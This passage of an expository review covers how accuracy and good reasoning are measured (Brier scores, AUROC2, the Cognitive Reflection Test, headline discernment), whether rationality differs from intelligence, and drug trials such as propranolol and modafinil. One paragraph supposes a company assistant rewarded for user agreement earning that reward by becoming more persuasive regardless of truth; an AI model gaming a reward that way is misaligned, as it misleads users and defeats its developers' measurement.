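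Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, add that the formula was designed for repeated questions of one kind, such as whether it will rain. In a tournament about elections, wars and share prices, the first answers listed for different questions have nothing in common. Calibration error and discrimination then depend partly on the order in which the organisers happened to list the answers. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the results over many possible orders.

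### Knowing which answers are right

Neither component shows that the woman in the example lacks metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. A credence of 10% in a claim is 90% confidence that it is false, so she is equally sure of all 20 answers, of which 14 are right and 6 are wrong.

AUROC2, the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. For each level of confidence, the curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers given with at least that much confidence. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means that every right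 answer was given with more confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes them no better than chance.

The woman scores 0.5. Suppose instead that she felt sure of ten answers, nine of them right, and hesitated over the other ten, five of them right. She would still have 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones, which make 84 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. She would be more confident in the right answer in 45 of those pairs and equally confident in both answers in 34. Counting each tie as half, her AUROC2 would be (45 + 17) / 84, or about 0.74, and she would know to check the answers she hesitated over.

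*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes this ability from metacognitive bias, the general tendency to give high or low confidence ratings. Simple correlations between confidence and accuracy depend on both. A very modest person who rates every answer "low confidence" will show no correlation, even if they can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. In theory, AUROC2 avoids this problem. The student whose pill lowers her confidence in every answer from 99% to 70% has an AUROC2 of 0.5 both before and after taking it.

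Task difficulty is a bigger problem for AUROC2. On a hard task many right answers are lucky guesses, and people have no reason to feel surer of a lucky guess than of an unlucky one. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data and found that AUROC2 rose steeply when the task became easier. A drug that only sharpened eyesight could therefore appear to improve self-knowledge on a visual task. AUROC2 also rose somewhat when Rahnev recoded people's confidence ratings to be higher, so in practice it isn't as free of confidence bias as it is in theory.

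Experimenters can avoid this by adjusting the task to keep accuracy equal. Hauser, Allen and colleagues did so in *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance* (2017), a trial in which the heart drug propranolol raised AUROC2. Experimenters can also divide a person's metacognitive sensitivity by the level an ideal observer would show with the same accuracy, a ratio Fleming and Lau call metacognitive efficiency. It depends much less on difficulty, but Rahnev found it unstable. When the same people took the test on different days, the agreement between their scores was only 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with 400 answers a day. Such measures are more useful for comparing conditions in an experiment than for telling one person how self-aware they are.

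### Tests of bias

Brier scores and AUROC2 measure how accurate people are, but they don't show why people make mistakes. Psychologists have designed other tests to detect particular kinds of error.

The most famous of these tests is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. In one version of an item, a drill and a hammer cost $330 together, the drill costs $300 more than the hammer, and the test-taker must work out the price of the hammer. The correct answer is $15. Most people think of $30, but then the drill would cost $330 and the pair $360. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave eight such items to 4,407 people. On this one, 67% answered $30 and 26% answered correctly.

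The Cognitive Reflection Test is supposed to show who stops to check a tempting answer, but it also requires some arithmetic. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, concluded that it measures calculation more than reflection. Meyer and colleagues, who included researchers from both sides of this dispute, compared the test with an ordinary mathematics test. Scores on the two correlated at 0.75, but the reflection test was better at predicting performance on trick questions that needed no mathematics, and worse at predicting performance in arithmetic. It therefore seems to measure something besides mathematical ability.

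Another of their results suggests that failing to stop and think is only part of the problem. When the researchers told people which items they had got wrong and let them try again, the average score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8, which means people corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes.

The test also covers a very narrow kind of error, and it quickly becomes less useful as people grow familiar with it. Someone who has learned how the hammer question works can solve every variant of it without becoming more careful elsewhere. This is a serious drawback for trials that test people before and after an intervention.

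Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak tried to measure more aspects of reasoning with their Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests. Some test skills, such as reasoning about probability and scientific evidence. Others test whether people avoid settling for the first answer that occurs to them, or whether they hold beliefs that interfere with good thinking, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. According to *Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book on the assessment, a short form with 11 of the subtests takes most people less than two hours.

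The battery covers many skills. Its designers chose quick subtests over the best-known test of each skill, according to Scattered Thoughts' *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017). The total score also combines skills and beliefs that need not improve together. A statistics course could raise it without reducing belief in conspiracy theories, so a trial that uses the battery should publish the results for each subtest.

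### Open-mindedness and headlines

Scales of actively open-minded thinking measure attitudes towards evidence. According to Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, the items cover willingness to consider other opinions, sensitivity to evidence against one's own beliefs, willingness to postpone a conclusion, and reflective thought. In a typical item, respondents say whether they think changing your mind is a sign of weakness. People who score high tend to do well on tests of bias and to avoid superstition and conspiracy theories.

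Stanovich and Toplak warn that researchers nearly always measure actively open-minded thinking by questionnaire. A person may sincerely value changing their mind and hardly ever do it, and a course that praises open-mindedness will teach its students which answers to give. Some items also don't work as intended. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, a study of Americans and Swiss, people who agreed that experts willingly admit uncertainty scored slightly lower on the rest of the scale in both countries, perhaps because they took the item as a question about experts rather than themselves. *The Ideological Turing Test* describes a behavioural alternative, in which people must argue for a position they reject well enough to convince its supporters. This is harder to fake, but someone can understand the other side perfectly and still ignore the evidence for it.

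In studies of misinformation, participants usually judge headlines. Discernment is the ability to believe the true ones and disbelieve the false ones. Researchers often score it by subtracting the share of false headlines a person believes from the share of true headlines they believe. A study that uses only false headlines can't measure discernment, because someone who disbelieves everything would get a perfect score.

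Even subtracting the share of false headlines people believe from the share of true ones can make general scepticism look like discernment. Suppose a reader believes 93% of true headlines and 69% of false ones, a difference of 24 points. After a course on fake news, the reader is warier of everything and believes 69% of true headlines and 31% of false ones. The difference is now 38 points, though the reader may be no better at telling true from false. The standard correction, which Fleming and Lau describe for people who are too ready to say "yes", converts each share to a position on a bell curve before subtracting. The result, called d′, is about 1 both before and after the course.

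Whether the reader is better off depends on how common false headlines are. If half the headlines in the test are false, the share the reader judges correctly rises from 62% to 69%. But if only one in ten headlines the reader normally sees is false, the same change lowers that share from 87% to 69%. A test with equal numbers of true and false headlines can therefore make a harmful course look useful.

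### Which questions matter, and what answers cost

All these scores treat every question as equally important. In the forecasting tournament that Merkle and Hartman studied, a question about a war counted as much towards a competitor's total as one about a minor move in a share price. A person could therefore score well on trivia while being badly wrong about their own health.

According to Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout's theory, strategic reliabilism, people reason well when they use their limited mental effort efficiently, applying methods that are reliable in a wide range of circumstances to problems that matter. Bishop and Trout favour simple statistical formulas, which often match or beat expert judgment and take almost no effort to use.

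Suppose someone makes 100 judgments a month. Ninety are minor, such as which queue will move faster, and ten are serious, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. They get 70% of each kind right. One method would raise their accuracy on the minor judgments to 80%, giving nine more right answers a month. Another would raise their accuracy on the serious ones to 90%, giving two more. By a plain count, the first method is better. But if one serious judgment matters as much as 20 minor ones, the second method's improvement is worth 40 minor judgments, compared with nine for the first.

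The time that reasoning takes can change the result again. If the method for queues takes two minutes per use, it takes three hours a month and yields 3 points an hour. If the method for symptoms takes half an hour per use, it takes five hours a month and yields 8 points an hour. If it took three hours per use, the yield would drop to 1.3 points an hour, and the person would do better to see a doctor whenever in doubt.

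The result depends entirely on the weight of 20, which no experiment can determine. That is a weakness of the proposal, but counting every question equally is also a choice of weights, and usually a worse one. A proper score can also take significance into account. The philosopher Ben Levinstein, building on results by the statistician Mark Schervish, scores a credence by how well decisions based on it would turn out, averaged over the decisions a person might face. Weighting some decisions more heavily changes the score but still gives people a reason to report their credences honestly.

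### Five tests for any technology

A sound score is useful only if the experimenter applies it at the right times. Anyone who claims that a technology improves people's beliefs should test how people perform while using it, when it is wrong, and after it is taken away. They should also test whether the benefit carries over to new kinds of problems and lasts for months.

Performance with the tool is the easiest thing to measure. Suppose people answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly on their own and 86 with an AI assistant that gets 90 right alone. That looks like a clear success, provided the unaided score comes from similar people answering the same questions. The test should also let people say that they don't know, because AI advice can make them less willing to admit ignorance, and forcing an answer would hide this effect.

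Average accuracy can hide how people do when the assistant is wrong. Suppose users answer correctly on 84 of the 90 questions that the assistant gets right, but on only 2 of the 10 that it gets wrong. If unaided people get 5 of those 10 right, the assistant has led its users to give up some correct answers. If the users then move to a subject where the assistant is right only 60% of the time, and trust it just as much, they will be right on about 64% of questions, which is worse than the 70% they managed alone. With these figures, the assistant helps only if it is right more than about 68% of the time. Experimenters can measure how users respond to errors by planting wrong answers, which is much safer than waiting for the assistant to make its own mistakes.

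Testing people without the tool shows whether using it has changed them. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes checking whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking with an AI about related topics. Worse answers would suggest that the AI is misleading them. A training course has to improve people's unaided performance, but a tool such as spectacles does not. For a tool that people always carry, the main worry is that their unaided performance will fall below where it started.

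Testing people on new kinds of problem shows what they have learned. Someone who has practised on health headlines may have picked up a cue, such as clumsy spelling, that is useless for judging financial news. Calibration training can similarly teach a person just to lower every confidence estimate. Saying 70% instead of 90% helps if they are right 70% of the time, but on easier questions, where they are right 95% of the time, it raises their calibration error from 0.0025 to 0.0625.

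A test on the same afternoon as the training can't distinguish a lasting habit from something fresh in the memory, so experimenters need to test people again months later. The later test needs new questions of equal difficulty, because people remember old ones. Experimenters also need to trace the people who dropped out, who may well be those the training helped least. If the study involves an AI tool, the company may have replaced the model in the meantime, so a tool that was right 90% of the time in spring needs testing again in autumn.

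### Questions without an agreed answer

These tests require known correct answers, which many of the questions people most want to get right don't have. Forecasting researchers can wait to see what happens, but this favours questions that will soon have a clear answer. Medical researchers often treat expert judgement as the correct answer. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, an experiment on classifying blood cells, used the cell types that three specialists had unanimously agreed on. This excludes the cells on which specialists disagree, where help would be most valuable.

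Some errors can be detected without knowing which claims are true. If someone gives a credence of 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its denial, the two add up to more than 1, as they should not. Changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 would make the person more accurate whether or not the claim is true. The squared gaps between the credences and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) would add up to 0.32 instead of 0.34 if the claim is true, and to 0.72 instead of 0.74 if it is false. But consistent credences can still be inaccurate, as when a person is certain of a falsehood and gives its denial zero credence.

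Researchers can also detect bias without knowing the truth. In Loftus and Palmer's car-accident experiment, groups that had seen the same film gave different speed estimates when the question used a different verb, so the wording must have distorted at least one group's estimates, whatever the real speed was. Researchers can test for political bias in the same way, by changing the party named in an argument and checking whether people judge the argument differently. A technology that shrinks the difference between the groups' answers has reduced a bias, but it may not have brought anyone closer to the truth, because both groups could now be equally wrong.

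A test of accuracy can end up measuring whether people agree with the researchers. Meyer and colleagues combined acceptance of evolution with rejection of religion and the paranormal in a single scale of beliefs, which was reasonable for studying what the reflection test predicts. The scale would be much harder to defend as a measure of accuracy, because the evidence for evolution is overwhelming, while philosophers still argue about whether God exists. If an AI tutor raised students' scores on such a scale, they might be better informed, or they might only agree more with the tutor's designers.

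### When a measure becomes a target

Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would start "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. A strictly proper score removes the incentive to do this if each person cares only about their own score, but the incentive returns when people compete with each other.

In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, two forecasters with credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in an event compete for one prize. If both report honestly, the forecaster at 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports a number above 0.9, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance, so the prize rewards her for reporting something she doesn't believe. Real competitors do this. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results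 explained that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, and then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, no contest can guarantee that reporting honestly is always a forecaster's best strategy. Their solution is a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with how far their proper score exceeds the others'. With many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If there are enough events, that will almost certainly be the most accurate forecaster.

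A lottery won't fix the other measures, on which scores can rise without people reasoning any better. Schools could drill pupils on hammer questions, and a media literacy course could raise its results by making people doubt everything. AI developers face a version of the same problem because, as Forethought points out, it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. If a company rewarded its assistant whenever users finished a conversation agreeing with the answer key, the assistant could earn the reward by becoming more convincing. Users' scores would rise as long as the assistant was right, and the company would discover the problem only by testing users on questions the assistant gets wrong.

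## Whether good reasoning differs from intelligence: studies of individual differences

If intelligence made people accurate and unbiased, anything that raised intelligence would also improve beliefs. Epistemic enhancement would then be the same as cognitive enhancement, and separate tests of bias would be unnecessary. Psychologists have checked whether intelligence and good reasoning go together by giving the same people tests of both and calculating the correlation between the scores. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other.

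### Stanovich's case for separating them

Keith Stanovich, who led the design of the rationality battery described earlier, coined "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he argues that intelligence tests leave out a large part of thinking, as well as the social and emotional skills that critics usually mention. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) divide the missing part of thinking into epistemic rationality, which means holding beliefs that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality, which means acting sensibly on one's goals and beliefs. Epistemic enhancement concerns the first, though many test batteries mix the two.

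Their main evidence is that scores on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate with intelligence at only about 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring these correlations shows that reasoning scores and intelligence share about 4% to 12% of their variation.

An intelligent person might reason badly because they don't check their answer or because they lack a piece of knowledge. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the tempting wrong answer to a question from the Cognitive Reflection Test. They could surely do the arithmetic, but they didn't stop to check. As an example of missing knowledge, suppose a virus infects 1 person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. A randomly chosen person who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the virus, because among 1,000 people there will be one real case and about 50 false alarms,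 but the most common answer is 95%.

If Stanovich and West are right, a drug that improved memory or mental speed would do little to help with either problem. The students need a habit of checking their answers, and people who answer 95% need to learn about base rates, meaning how common something is before taking any test result into account.

The Cognitive Reflection Test gives only limited support to the view that good reasoning differs from intelligence, because its scores overlap heavily with those of an ordinary mathematics test, as Meyer and colleagues found.

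### Measurement error and latent variables

The low correlations that Stanovich and West cite are weaker evidence than they look. Many bias tests have only a few questions, so luck and passing inattention affect the scores a good deal. A noisy test can't correlate strongly with another test, even if both measure the same ability.

Psychologists can estimate how noisy a test is from its internal consistency, a figure between 0 and 1 that reflects how well its items agree with one another. The standard correction for noise is:

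corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(consistency of test A × consistency of test B).

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tested 331 adults from Atlanta, about half of whom had never been to college. One of their bias tests told people that a group contained, for example, 996 women and 4 men, then described a randomly chosen member in stereotypically male terms. The correct answer is that the person is still probably a woman. Scores on this test correlated at 0.33 with scores on a standard test of reasoning about patterns. Correcting for the consistency of the two tests (0.46 and 0.81, respectively) raises the correlation to 0.33 ÷ √(0.46 × 0.81), or about 0.54.

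Burgoyne and colleagues went further by using latent variables, which researchers don't observe directly but estimate from what several tests have in common. Luck on one reasoning test is unlikely to explain why someone does well on three different ones. In theory, the part of the scores that all the tests share is free of measurement error.

They estimated general intelligence from ten tests and rationality from three, and the two latent variables correlated at 0.54. That is a much closer link than Stanovich and West's figures suggest, but the two still share only 29% of their variation. A model that treated them as identical fitted significantly worse. For comparison, reasoning about new problems and control of attention initially correlated at 0.93 in the same data, and the researchers couldn't distinguish those two statistically until they dropped one of the attention tests. The rationality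 tests also still shared some variation after the researchers removed the effect of general intelligence.

The factor that the rationality tests shared may not be rationality, though. It mostly reflected one test, the conjunction fallacy. In that test's best-known item, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist, and choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The average correlation among the original four rationality tests was only 0.24. On one of them, a medical problem like the virus example, people who did well on the other tests were further from the right answer. Burgoyne and colleagues tried other ways of scoring this problem, got the same pattern and left it out. They also acknowledge that the remaining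 tests may have correlated partly because their formats were similar.

Other results point to more overlap between good reasoning and intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues report that scores on Stanovich's own full battery of rationality tests correlate at about 0.70 with scores on a short test of vocabulary and analogies, so the two share 48% of their variation. They also cite a study in which thinking dispositions, such as the willingness to deliberate, explained only 3% of the variation in rationality after accounting for college entrance scores. However, people who score badly on tests of decision-making have bad outcomes such as bankruptcy more often, and intelligence doesn't fully explain the link.

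Timothy Bates's twin study, *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, is the most direct recent challenge to Stanovich. Twins took an intelligence test and a test of whether they thought carefully or leapt to conclusions, and Bates compared three statistical models of how the two traits were related. Identical twins share more of their genes than fraternal twins do, so if one twin's intelligence predicts the other's rationality better in identical pairs, the same genes probably affect both traits. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that rationality was very closely tied to general intelligence, and that irrational choices might be another sign of lower intelligence. This is strong evidence against treating careful thinking as a separate faculty. But a test of leaping to conclusions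 covers only a small part of what Stanovich means by rationality, and results for some of the other parts are quite different.

### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own opinions. According to Stanovich and West, it is almost unrelated to intelligence among university students.

In one of their experiments, people read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Of these, 78% thought the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, the American car it actually described, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Participants of above-average intelligence showed the bias just as strongly as the rest. In another study, Stanovich and West looked at 15 beliefs that people tend to hold when it suits them. For example,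 smokers were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller in the more intelligent half of the sample for any of the 15 beliefs.

University students vary less in intelligence than the general public, which makes correlations with intelligence harder to detect. But several of the correlations were zero, which this narrower range is unlikely to explain.

Stanovich and West think that how much intelligence helps depends mainly on whether the task warns people to set their opinions aside. Consider the argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health." The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. When researchers tell people to judge only whether the conclusion follows, more intelligent people are better at ignoring what they know about cigarettes. People reading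 the news get no such warning, and intelligence helps them much less because they don't notice that there is anything to correct.

The Linda problem fits this explanation. Burgoyne and colleagues showed people both statements together, which invites a comparison, and scores correlated at 0.39 with the test of pattern reasoning. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave different versions of a conjunction problem to different people, so that nobody could compare them, and found that ability made no difference. But the explanation doesn't account for their results on outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it). More able people were less prone to both, although each person again saw only one version of each problem.

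### The bias blind spot

People who knew they had a bias might correct for it without being warned. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see more bias in others than in oneself. Researchers usually measure it by describing a bias, asking people how much they show it and how much the average person does, and subtracting one rating from the other.

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that cognitive ability did not reduce the bias blind spot. As Mandel and colleagues describe the results, people who scored higher on college entrance exams, the Cognitive Reflection Test or open-minded thinking had slightly larger blind spots. They were not generally less biased on tests of the biases themselves.

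*The New Yorker* covered this research under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* points out that the coverage misread the research. West and colleagues found that intelligence doesn't protect people from the blind spot, but they stated twice that more able people are less prone to most other biases.

West and colleagues relied on students' self-reported entrance scores, which are open to error and exaggeration. Mandel and colleagues instead gave people an ability test in two online experiments with 653 and 404 Canadians and Americans. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the first experiment rated their own bias at 4.20 on average and that of the average participant at 4.73. The blind spot had a correlation of 0.20 with ability in both experiments, a small effect equivalent to 4% of the variation. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues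 had earlier found either no relation or a slightly negative one, using different biases and self-reported scores.

The correlation also had a different source in each experiment. In the first, more able people rated themselves as less biased, while in the second they rated other people as more biased. That makes it hard to believe in a single trait of self-deception that grows with intelligence.

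If the more able people were right to think themselves less biased, those who claimed to be less prone to a particular bias should have shown less of it when tested. In the second experiment, this was true of only one of the six biases, the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others.

Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. The questionnaire describes each bias as common, so people reasonably conclude that the average participant has it, but not necessarily that they do. Participants agreed more closely about others than about themselves, which fits this explanation. But the average self-rating should still equal the group's true average, so either people underrate their own bias or they overrate everyone else's. Someone designing an intervention would need to know which, and a questionnaire cannot show this.

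### Numeracy and politics

A worse possibility is that ability makes people better at defending what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They measured participants' numeracy, which covers mathematical skill and the inclination to use numbers carefully, then asked them to interpret a table of results from an invented experiment.

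For some participants, the table showed how many people's rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Suppose that 200 cream users improved and 100 got worse, while 100 non-users improved and 25 got worse. Then 67% of users improved, compared with 80% of non-users, so the results don't suggest that the cream works. Someone could wrongly conclude that it does by noticing only that more users improved than got worse, or that more users than non-users improved. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. Other participants saw the same numbers labeled as crime figures from cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns. The researchers also switched the column labels for half of each group, so that the correct answer about handgun bans was sometimes the one liberals would welcome and sometimes the one conservatives would.

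As expected, more numerate people did much better with the skin cream. With the gun ban, answers divided along political lines, and the division was widest among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues attribute this to people's incentives. One citizen's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on policy, but an opinion their friends think is wrong can lose them those friends' trust. People therefore have a reason to use their skill selectively, accepting a convenient first impression and looking harder at an inconvenient one.

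Numerate people can be more polarised than others without being more partisan. Suppose everyone accepts the shortcut answer when it suits their politics and checks the figures only when it doesn't. If 80% of numerate people and 20% of the others can find the right answer by checking, the success rate is 80 points higher in the first group, and 20 points higher in the second, when the shortcut answer is unwelcome. The numerate group would be more polarised, but also right more often overall.

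The finding that numeracy increases the bias has not held up well. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the study with a large sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and did not find this effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. Participants read the data in politically slanted ways, but the most numerate were not more polarised. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, note a Swedish experiment on immigration and crime in which numeracy partly protected people against the bias.

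An earlier failure to replicate, by Ballarini and Sloman, is weaker evidence than the preregistered study. They were mainly testing a way to reduce bias, and a guest post for Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. On present evidence, people do read figures in a partisan way, but there is little reason to think that teaching them mathematics would make this bias worse.

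### From correlations to interventions

All these studies compare different people, while an enhancement has to change the same person. Whether two traits correlate across people doesn't establish whether changing one trait in a person would change the other. Tall people tend to weigh more than short people, but a diet reduces weight without affecting height. Similarly, intelligence and careful reasoning could correlate strongly, and even share genes, yet a drug that improved memory might leave people as careless as before.

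A weak correlation between knowledge and scores is also a poor guide to whether teaching would help. If nobody in a sample has learned how to handle base rates, knowledge of base rates can't explain differences in their scores, but an hour's teaching might still improve everyone's answers to questions like the one about the virus.

Burgoyne and colleagues found a correlation of 0.44 between rationality and working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The correlation fell to 0.10 after they adjusted for how well people could control their attention. They suggest that controlled attention helps people suppress the first answer that comes to mind. These results don't establish that attention training makes people more rational, because better schooling or greater effort on the day could have raised scores on tests of both attention and rationality. If so, attention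 training would improve only attention.

To learn whether one ability affects another, researchers have to change the first and see whether the second changes too. In *The Causal Impact of Objective Numeracy on Judgments*, Chesney, Shoots-Reinhard and Peters (2021) trained people in approximate arithmetic and found that their judgments of risk became more consistent. This is better evidence that numeracy affects judgment than any correlation could be, although consistent judgments can still be wrong. In the propranolol trial mentioned earlier, by contrast, the drug improved people's sense of when they were right while the experimenters held their accuracy steady.

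## Drugs and brain stimulation: laboratory trials

Most drug trials in healthy people measure capacity, such as how much people remember or how long they can concentrate. The gains are modest. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a pooled analysis which found that methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, had some effect on healthy people's memory but did not significantly improve their attention or their ability to plan and control themselves. *The impact of neuroscience on society* finds that methylphenidate and amphetamine improve learning mainly on tests taken after a delay. These results do not show whether the drugs made people's beliefs more accurate. A few small trials come closer by measuring how people change their beliefs or how well they know when they are wrong.

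### Propranolol and knowing when one is wrong

The propranolol trial belongs to this smaller group. Hauser and colleagues gave 20 healthy volunteers 40 mg of propranolol, another 20 400 mg of amisulpride, and a further 20 a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who got what. Propranolol blocks some of the receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that helps regulate arousal. Amisulpride blocks receptors for dopamine.

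The volunteers then watched 1,100 dots move across a screen for a quarter of a second, said whether the dots were drifting left or right overall, and moved a slider to show how confident they were. They got no feedback. A program kept adjusting the difficulty so that everyone would be right about 71% of the time.

People on propranolol had metacognitive sensitivity (measured by AUROC2) 1.26 standard deviations higher than people on placebo, which is a very large difference for a psychological experiment. This was mainly because the propranolol group was less confident in its wrong answers. The two groups were about equally confident in their right answers. Amisulpride made no clear difference.

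Because the program adjusted the difficulty to keep people at 71% accuracy, their accuracy couldn't show whether propranolol had improved their perception. If it had, the program would have had to make the dots harder to read, but the difficulty setting did not differ significantly between the groups. The randomly assigned drug therefore changed how well people judged their own answers without detectably changing how well they perceived the dots. This is more direct evidence that the two abilities can change separately than any correlation between people's test scores.

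The trial had only twenty people per group, so the estimate of 1.26 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.9. In a trial this small, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so significant results tend to overstate the true effect, and the trial could have missed a moderate effect on perception. Hauser and colleagues tested each person only once, so nobody knows how good the propranolol group's self-knowledge was before the pill. Propranolol differed clearly from placebo, but its difference from amisulpride narrowly missed significance, so the trial provides little evidence on whether noradrenaline matters more than dopamine.

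One of the journal's referees complained that "metacognition" was a grand name for rating one's confidence after a perceptual decision. The referee also pointed out that propranolol acts on the heart as well as the brain, and that a calmer body might change how sure people feel. Hauser and colleagues replied that the average pulse was 56 on propranolol and 63 on placebo, and that the result held after they adjusted for pulse.

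The same 60 people also played a card game, which Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2018) describe in *Beta-Blocker Propranolol Modulates Decision Urgency During Sequential Information Gathering*. Each game had 25 face-down cards, and players could turn over as many as they liked before guessing whether most were yellow or blue. In half the games, turning over cards carried no points penalty, so there was no reason to stop before being certain. The propranolol group still stopped sooner than the placebo group (d = 0.81). It didn't win significantly fewer points, and its guesses matched the cards on view about as often as the placebo group's did. But if the drug gave people a better sense of when they might be wrong, they should have turned over more cards than the placebo group when there was no penalty.

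### The attempt to replicate it

Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, tried to repeat the propranolol result. Their design was better in one respect, because each participant could serve as their own comparison. The 30 people who finished took propranolol, a placebo and L-DOPA (which the body turns into dopamine) on separate days at least a week apart. They judged which of two circles contained more dots and rated their confidence after every answer. The difficulty was again adjusted to keep accuracy steady.

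This time metacognition was, if anything, worse on propranolol. Ershadmanesh and colleagues used metacognitive efficiency, the ratio that corrects for accuracy, and estimated an 81% probability that propranolol had lowered it. Researchers usually want 95% or more, so this is only weak evidence of harm. The estimate fell in all 30 people, but these are not 30 independent results, because the statistical model pulls each person's estimate towards the group's average. In a second task, which involved learning whose vegetables were selling well, the researchers scored people's confidence by the same squared-gap method as the Brier score. People did slightly worse on propranolol there too, though a follow-up test narrowly missed significance.

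It is unclear why the two trials disagree. Ershadmanesh and colleagues gave the dots task at the end of a long session, and suggest that people's arousal may have dropped too far for the drug to help. Many brain chemicals work best at a middling level, but this explanation fits improvement and decline equally well, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take propranolol. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* gives some indirect support to the first trial, since hydrocortisone raises levels of the stress hormone cortisol and propranolol blocks another part of the stress response. So far, one small trial has found a large improvement, and the one attempt to repeat it has leaned towards a decline.

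### Modafinil, confidence and the knapsack

Drugs that keep people awake might make them feel sharper than they are. Baranski and Pigeau reported in 1997 that modafinil made sleep-deprived people overestimate their performance on cognitive tests. This is a concern for anyone who takes it to get through a night shift, because they may not realize that they are impaired and should ask a colleague to check their work.

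A trial can show overconfidence only if it compares people's judgments of their performance with their actual performance, and many trials don't. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* describes a study in which 100 mg of modafinil raised ten pilots' ratings of their own vigour, alertness and confidence over 37 hours without sleep. Those ratings alone don't show that the pilots were overconfident, because their performance may have improved as much as their confidence did.

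The most informative trial in rested people measured performance on a hard problem instead of confidence. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 single doses of methylphenidate (30 mg), dextroamphetamine (15 mg), modafinil (200 mg) and a placebo, in four sessions at least a week apart. The doses were at the high end of medical practice, to match how people use these drugs without a prescription.

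The task was the knapsack problem, in which a person tries to choose the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the items are a 6 kg lamp worth $66 and two 5 kg radios worth $50 each. The obvious method is to start with the item worth most per kilogram. That is the lamp, at $11 a kilogram, but then neither radio fits and the total is $66, whereas the two radios together are worth $100. A dozen items have 4,096 possible combinations, and each extra item doubles the number, so nobody can try them all. Bowman and colleagues chose the problem because many everyday tasks, such as shopping on a budget or planning a delivery route, are hard in the same way.

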